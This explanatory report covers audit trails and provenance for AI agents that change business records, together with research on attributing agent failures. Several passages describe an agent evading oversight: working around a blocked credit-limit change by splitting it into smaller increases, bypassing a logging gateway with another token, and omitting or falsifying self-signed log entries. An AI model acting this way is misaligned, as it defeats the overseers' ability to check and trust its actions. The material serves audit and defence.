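The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, already has a general model for this kind of information. *PROV-DM* (2013) describes how things came to exist in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as an email. An activity, such as an update, happens over a period of time. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, so the term covers both the employee and the AI agent.

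The payment-terms change looks like this in PROV:

```text
update-7731     used                email-5531
update-7731     used                terms-30-days
terms-60-days   wasGeneratedBy      update-7731
terms-60-days   wasDerivedFrom      terms-30-days
update-7731     wasAssociatedWith   records-agent
records-agent   actedOnBehalfOf     finance-employee
```

Each line reads as a short sentence. The old and new terms are separate entities because PROV treats a changed thing as a new version. The company can attach the instruction to the fifth line as a "plan", W3C's term for the steps an agent intends to follow. PROV's core has no relation for approval, but the company can describe the manager's review as a second activity whose result the update used.

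The last line resembles the employee and agent names in a delegation token. Under W3C's definition of the relation, whoever delegates the work "retains some responsibility" for its outcome. It is up to the company to decide how much responsibility the finance employee has for a misread email.

The first line records only that the agent read the email, not that the email affected the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. If the agent had read 12 emails during the update, the record would have 12 "used" lines, and someone would still have to work out which email led to the 60-day terms. The company could add a line stating that the new terms derived from email 5531, but PROV has no test for whether it is correct.

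*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover language models. It adds separate items for the prompt, the model and its settings, the model's response, and the tool that the agent used, and links them to the ordinary steps before and after. In the paper's example, an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer printed by a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a bad choice for one layer can affect the layers above. A researcher can follow the links forward to find everything that a wrong decision affected.

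The wholesaler could use the same kind of search to find every invoice that used the mistaken 60 days. Souza and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary. Their first implementation stores only the agent's name and identifier, so it would not show which version misread the email.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' work, points out that PROV cannot directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. A further extension could record that the email does not support the statement "the customer has agreed to 60 days", but a person or another program would first have to read the email and judge what it means.

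### Approvals given before the agent starts

An investigator may also need to know who allowed records-agent to change payment terms at all. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that follows a language model from selection and training through daily use. The log includes separate entries for approvals alongside those for technical changes. Each approval entry names the person who made the decision and gives the reason, scope, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

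Suppose the finance director approved records-agent on condition that it changed terms only for customers with signed agreements. A month later, an employee edited the instructions to accept agreements by email. The log would contain both events, so the investigator could see that the agent's current instructions went beyond what the director had approved. The log would also help with the Copilot Studio problem, in which someone restores an agent's old instructions before anyone investigates.

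Ojewale and colleagues say that an audit trail establishes the order of events but does not explain what caused them. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Their log would show which model was running, with what instructions, and who had approved it. The bank would still have to interview staff and study other records to find out why this customer got bad advice.

They also wrote a small open-source program to test whether such a log is practical. Developers can attach it to common training tools with a few lines of code, and managers can enter approvals without touching the software. This shows the log is fairly easy to build. They leave the question of whether auditors would reach better conclusions with it to future research.

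### How a hash chain exposes an alteration

A hash chain makes it harder for someone, such as a sales manager who regrets an approval, to change the log. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. Sharif uses a standard hash function called SHA-256, as do Ojewale and colleagues. Nobody has found two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

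In a chain, each hash depends on the current entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash for entry i. The first entry has no predecessor, so the calculation starts from a fixed value.

Suppose the log has four entries, and the manager later changes the second from "60 days" to "45 days" so that the agent appears to have exceeded its permission. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

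| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Recalculated after the alteration | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads email 5531 | a41f | a41f | Yes |
| 2 | Sales manager approves 60 days | 7c02 | 3f90 | No |
| 3 | Agent changes terms from 30 to 60 days | e9b6 | b27e | No |
| 4 | Session ends | 18d3 | 6a55 | No |

Entries 3 and 4 still have their original text, but their hashes fail because each is calculated partly from the previous entry's hash. The investigator can therefore start looking at the first mismatch.

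Sharif's format works in almost the same way but stores each entry's hash in the next entry. The last entry has no next entry to hold its hash, so the company needs a signature or a separate copy of that hash to detect a change to the last entry.

The manager could evade the chain's check by changing the text and then recalculating the last three hashes, which would make the log consistent again. To detect the change, an investigator would need a copy of the original final hash, 18d3, kept somewhere the manager could not reach.

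### What signatures add

A digital signature is a code that a program calculates from an entry and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the gateway signs every entry, the manager can alter entry 2 and recalculate the hashes but cannot produce a valid signature without the gateway's private key. Sharif estimates that signing and hashing an entry takes about two milliseconds.

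A valid signature shows only which key signed the entry, so a key shared by the agent and the nightly script would have the same weakness as their shared account.

An agent that writes its own entries and holds the signing key can leave out a step or record a false one. Sharif allows agents to sign their own entries at the two lowest trust levels, but recommends a separate recorder with its own key at higher levels. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another individual internet draft, the platform that runs the log signs every entry, so the agent never has the key.

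### Alterations and omissions that a chain can miss

Hashes and signatures protect an entry only after a program has written it. If a faulty gateway records an approval that the sales manager never gave, the chain will preserve the false entry and the signature will be valid. The manager's own email or phone might show that no request arrived.

A chain also can't show that the agent did nothing else. If the agent found another token, as the one at PocketOS did, it could edit the CRM without going through the gateway. The log would have no entry for the edit, and all its hashes would still match. The company can look for such edits in the CRM by searching for changes under the agent's account that have no provenance identifier. This works less well with a shared account, because the marketing sync's changes may have no identifier either.

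Deletions can go unnoticed too. Sharif's format starts a new chain for each session, so deleting an entire session leaves every other chain intact. Removing the last few entries of a session also leaves the links between the earlier ones intact, although the missing closing entry should arouse suspicion. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has shortened the log, but for entries missing from the end, this is true only if the auditor has the last hash or the number of entries from another source.

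The hardest case is an administrator who controls the whole log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system Zhang built to record agents' actions on a person's own computer. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, alter the stored data and rebuild the log. If that person also had the signing key, the new signatures would be valid.

The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside auditor or a timestamping service. The administrator can rebuild the company's log but can't change the outside copy of the hash. An entry can still be altered undetected before the next hash is sent. If the company sends a hash every midnight, an administrator can alter a 2 p.m. entry at 5 p.m. the same day.

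Sharif recommends having someone other than the agent's operator keep a second complete copy of the log, and comparing the two copies every hour or day. Unlike a lodged hash, this copy would also contain the original text of an altered entry. But it costs more and stores the same personal information in another place.

Zhang uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain, arranging the hashes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to a single hash at the top. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the company supplies only the entry and 448 bytes of hashes. An auditor with a trusted copy of the top hash could check customer 10482's change without seeing any other customer's.

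### A hash in place of the email

An agent's inputs often contain personal information. A customer's email might include a name and phone number, or explain that the owner is ill and needs more time to pay. Sharif's draft therefore forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the audit trail, which holds their hashes instead. A company that wants to keep the original text must put it in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record_id.

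If the company keeps only the hash, an investigator cannot read what the agent read. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of AI in research software, lists the exact input among the details people may need to interpret a model's decision. In the wholesaler's case, the email is the only evidence that the customer asked a question and did not agree to anything.

A hash can confirm that a document is the right one if someone else still has a copy. The investigator could take email 5531 from the mailbox, calculate its hash and compare it with the hash in the log. But the agent's full input might have combined the email, the instruction and the customer's record in one text. The investigator would have to rebuild that text exactly, because one extra space would change the hash, and a mismatch would not show which part was wrong. A separate hash for each document would avoid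 this.

Hashes also protect privacy less well when the original content is easy to guess. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the content from its hash, which is a fair assumption for a long email. But the tool's parameters might be just a customer number and one of ten payment terms. With 30,000 customers, there are only 300,000 combinations, and an ordinary laptop could calculate all their hashes in seconds. A curious employee who knew the format could find the values by matching these hashes against the recorded one, and so could an investigator whose other records had been lost.

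It is sensible to keep the text in the separate system for a limited time and the hashes for longer. The draft permits this but does not require it, so a company could follow the draft and have no readable inputs when a customer complains.

### Storage, deletion requests and staff privacy

The log itself takes little space. Sharif estimates that 10,000 entries a day would need between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. Eight years of entries, the period for which Indian companies must keep their accounts, would fit in about 58 gigabytes. Storing the original emails and instructions would take more space, about 180 gigabytes a year if each entry came with 50 kilobytes of text. Most companies could still afford that, and they can save space by storing a repeated instruction once.

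The draft recommends keeping entries for at least six months, or 12 for high-risk systems. Even an entry kept for 12 months could expire before year-end auditors examined a change made in January.

Longer retention also means more personal data to protect and, sometimes, erase. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted in certain circumstances. If the email is in a separate system, the company can delete it there without changing the chain. If the personal data is in an entry, Sharif requires a "tombstone", a replacement that keeps the entry's identifiers and original hash but not its content.

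The tombstone's hash does not match the one stored in the next entry, so the checking software has to accept the stored original hash instead. Someone could exploit this by replacing an embarrassing entry with a tombstone and calling it a privacy deletion. The investigator would at least see that an entry was missing, with a date and a reason, and could ask to see the customer's deletion request. The original signature would not help, because the content it covered would be gone.

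A detailed log also records how employees behave. It could show how many tasks the employee in finance gives the agent, at what hours, and how many seconds the sales manager spends on each approval. A company could use these details to rank its staff, and an employee who expects that may use a private agent instead of the logged one. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse for monitoring workers, and want access to the logs to be recorded too.

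Sharif suggests identifying people in the log by a pseudonym or role. A role protects privacy but may not identify the person. If the wholesaler has three sales managers, "sales manager" does not show which of them approved the 60 days. A separate code for each manager would, provided the company keeps the list of names and lets only a few authorised people open it.

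## Experiments on reconstructing what an agent did

Ojewale and colleagues built an audit log but left open whether it would help auditors reach better conclusions. Other researchers have since tested parts of that question by measuring how much time detailed logging takes, how much an auditor can recover without logs, and how often software finds the input or the mistake behind an agent's action.

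### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The table applies them to the wholesaler.

| Condition | What the auditor needs to know | How a log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | It shows that the agent updated a customer, but not which one |
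| Coverage of the whole run | What happened before and after | It omits attempts that a rule blocked |
| Checkable policy | Whether the action followed the rules | It has no field for approval |
| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was behind the action | It names records-agent but not the employee in finance |
| Trustworthy evidence | Whether anyone has altered the log | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

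For each condition, Nian and colleagues measure both whether evidence exists and how good it is. Suppose an auditor needs five facts to reconstruct a change: the customer, the field, the old value, the new value and the time. A log with an entry for each of the wholesaler's 4,000 changes has full coverage, but if each entry gives only the time, the auditor has just one of the five facts needed for each change.

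Auditors need a record of the whole run because an action can look innocent on its own. Suppose an agent tries to raise a customer's credit limit from $10,000 to $50,000, and a rule blocks the change because it is too large. The agent then raises the limit by $8,000 five times. A log of successful changes would contain only five permitted increases. An auditor would also need a record of the blocked attempt to see that the agent had worked around the rule.

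### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues also prove a short proposition about rules that a program can check. Let N be the set of fields needed to check a rule, and K the set of fields that the log keeps about the relevant steps. The auditor can decide whether the company followed the rule only if

N ⊆ K

which means that every field in N is also in K. If even one needed field is absent from all the relevant entries, the result is neither "complied" nor "violated" but "undecidable".

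To check the rule "every credit limit change needs prior approval", an auditor needs the customer, the new limit, the time of the change, the approver, the limit approved and the time of the approval. If the company records everything except the time of the approval, the auditor can't tell whether a manager approved a customer's $50,000 limit before the agent set it or an hour later. The same problem affects every other approved change. If the company starts recording approval times today, the auditor still can't check earlier changes.

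The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions, and Nian and colleagues call it "not a deep result". It is also slightly stricter than an auditor would be in practice. If the list of approvals is complete and a change is not on it, the auditor can tell without a time that the change broke the rule. The missing time matters only for changes that someone approved.

### The cost of recording each action before it happens

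Nian and colleagues use results from Aegis to address a company's possible concern that such detailed records would slow its agents down. Aegis, which some of them built, is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call, Aegis scans the arguments for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and writes a signed entry in a hash chain.

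Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The wholesaler's 4,000 changes would take about half a minute longer in total.

False alarms could take up more time than the logging. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate 4,000 legitimate changes would trigger 48 false alarms. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had chosen those attacks themselves.

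Aegis's entries contained the session and the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents that had passed the task along. If the employee in finance asks a finance assistant, which hands the job to records-agent, the log may identify only records-agent. Nian and colleagues list recording the full chain as an open problem. The nested names in a delegation token are one possible solution, but Aegis did not test them.

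The paper also cites 617 security flaws in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical, as a sign that most agents are not ready for auditing. This is indirect evidence, because a project can have insecure tools and still keep a good log.

### Identifying an agent from its text

Sometimes the log is gone and only the agent's output survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested whether the text alone could identify the agent. Their method depends on how language models produce text, which is in small pieces called tokens, such as words or parts of words (unrelated to access tokens).

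The researchers gave each agent a secret key that made it slightly more likely to choose some tokens and less likely to choose others. A single token is almost no help in identifying the agent, but a longer passage shows a pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys examines the text 64 tokens at a time and looks for the key that best fits the pattern. A change in the best-fitting key suggests that another agent took over.

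In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two ordinary language models given unmarked text got less than a third right. Older methods of marking text did almost as well as the new one in some tests, scoring up to 84%.

A separate test used the recovered names to find which agent had caused a failure. The failed agent runs came from Who&When, a collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled and labelled in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* With the agents' names intact, the three search methods found the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed all the names, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5% with marked text, and to between 0% and 4.2% without it.

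The comparison sets a very low bar, because a method that has to name an agent will score close to zero when the text contains no names. Zhang and colleagues calculated that picking an agent at random would be right 29% of the time on the kind of log this test mainly used, so an auditor with a list of the agents could have done better by guessing.

The method would be even less useful for a changed number in a ledger. The hidden signal comes from choices between equally acceptable words, such as "changed", "updated" and "revised". An agent that has to enter payment terms of 60 days has no such choice. If its key pushed it towards 90, the entry might help identify the agent, but the terms would be wrong. Every agent given the task would write the same "60", so the number wouldn't help tell them apart.

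A long note that the agent writes beside the change could contain a usable signal, provided nobody rewrites it. Translating text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. The method also requires every agent to use its key, and the researchers did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal.

### Finding the input behind an action

When the log survives, an investigator may want to know which of the agent's inputs led to a change. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that the answer depends on what the investigator asks. If an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while the customer's message explains why it cancelled that particular booking. Their software therefore takes a question along with the log and returns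 the step where the answer originated and the later steps that passed it on.

The test used 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. Most of the runs were customer service conversations in which an agent looked up and changed records, and the rest came from a security test in which agents may encounter malicious instructions. A language model drafted the correct answers, and people checked them.

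The method uses three small language models, none of which has to be the model that ran the agent. Each one works through the same steps:

1. It reads the log and compares the action that the agent took with an alternative, such as proceeding without the value in question.
2. It measures how strongly each part of the log affects the choice between the two.
3. It gives more weight to parts whose wording is close to the question, then ranks the steps.

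If all three models put the same step first, the software accepts it. Otherwise a fourth model chooses from their top candidates.

On the 1,041 questions reserved for the main test, the software found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models that simply read the whole log, managed 60.4%. Behind that narrow lead are large differences between types of question:

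| Question | Liu and colleagues' software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Someone investigating a wrong payment term or invoice amount would mostly ask where the value came from, and the new software did worst on such questions. In one test, a customer asked an agent to find their new address in past orders. The agent found the postcode 77242 in an order at step 12, used it to update another order at step 17, and then changed the customer's account. When asked where the postcode came from, the software chose step 17 instead of step 12. In about 73% of its wrong answers to such questions, it similarly chose a later mention of the value instead of the source.

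The same error could hide the cause of the wholesaler's mistaken 60 days. Suppose the agent reads the customer's question in email 5531, writes "customer agreed to 60 days" in its working notes, and then updates the CRM. If the software pointed an investigator to the notes, the investigator would find a record of an agreement and would have to read the email to learn that the customer hadn't agreed.

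The software took 7.4 seconds per question, so it could process all 4,000 of the wholesaler's changes in about eight hours. But at 36.5% accuracy, roughly 2,500 of the answers would be wrong.

Some questions may not have a single right answer. At least one reviewer queried the labelled source for 246 of the 1,396 questions because another step was also plausible. The reviewers then agreed on an answer, but an investigator and an employee whose job depends on the answer might disagree.

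Liu and colleagues warn that the evidence they recover does not establish what caused the model's decision or who is responsible for it. Email 5531 mentions 60 days, but the agent's instructions might also give 60 days as the default for wholesale customers, in which case the agent could have entered the same number without the email. A plausible source needs checking, as does an agent's own explanation of a mistake.

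A company could check whether the email led the agent to enter 60 days by running the agent again on a copy of the CRM without the email. If the agent still enters 60 days, the email was not necessary. The company would need the original version of the agent, its instructions and the old data, and should repeat the run several times because a model's output can vary. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for this kind of rerun in its title.

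### Finding the step that went wrong

Who&When defines a mistake in a similar way. A step is a "decisive error" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several, the earliest counts. The collection has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that often required web searches. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, deciding which agent and step were at fault. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

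In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step, from the agents' logs. The model found the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. When it read the log one step at a time, it found the right step only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, it almost never found the right step.

Later methods have improved on this considerably. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) maps how the steps influence one another. The table separates the logs of automatically generated teams of agents, which average nine steps, from those of a hand-built team, which average 52. For 2025, each column shows the best result from three methods run without access to the correct answer.

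| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026 | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, August 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The studies used different language models, so small differences between their results mean little. Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step in about 70% of the longer logs. An agent that updated 2,600 customers one at a time would produce a log 50 times as long. Researchers have begun to test longer runs, and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used 1,140 logs with an average of 156 steps. Its method selects the steps that contributed to the final result. It beat the most accurate of ten other methods by about two to three percentage points while processing much less text.

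A method can identify the agent responsible for a failure without finding the step where the error occurred. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the longer logs but the right step in only 6.9%. A manager who acted on such a result might rewrite the right agent's instructions to fix a problem that wasn't in them.

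Choosing a single decisive error is also partly a convention. For email 5531, correcting either the agent's misreading or the sales manager's approval would have prevented the mistake. Under the Who&When rule, the agent is at fault because its error came earlier. The company may reasonably care more about the approval, since a manager who sees the emails could catch other misreadings too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that several studies have criticised using a single labelled step.

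Researchers deliberately created the failures in a newer collection, Who&When Pro, to avoid disputes over the labels. *ReCast* (2026) reports that it contains 12,326 originally successful runs, each with one inserted error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as nearly solved for runs with only one agent. That is encouraging for a company with a single agent in its CRM, though an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent makes on its own, such as misreading a polite email.

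### Who acted, which input mattered and which step was wrong

These studies measure three different things, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on another. The table shows how each measure applies to email 5531.

| Question | Answer in this case | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | records-agent | 82% to 87% of tokens assigned correctly, for marked text without logs |
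| Which input led to the action? | Email 5531 | 64.5% across all questions; for the origin of a value, 36.5%, or 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Which step was the error? | The agent's misreading of the email | 55.2% in short logs and 29.3% in longer ones |

Software can help an investigator with the last two questions by narrowing down what to read. For the first, a company does much better to record the agent's identity at the time of each action. The studies of inputs and errors depend on such records, because their logs already show which agent or person took each step.

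None of the studies used logs from a real company's CRM or accounting system. Liu and colleagues came closest, with tests in which agents change addresses and bookings in the databases of simulated shops and airlines. Nian and colleagues examined only open-source projects and have not yet fully audited a working system under their five conditions.

The test logs are also much tidier than the wholesaler's. Each comes from a single run and contains the agent's messages and tool calls in order. The wholesaler has 4,000 rows that mix a script's changes with an agent's under one account, and its record of the agent's session may have expired. Nobody has measured how often an investigator could tell the script's changes from the agent's in such a history, or how often they would blame the wrong employee.
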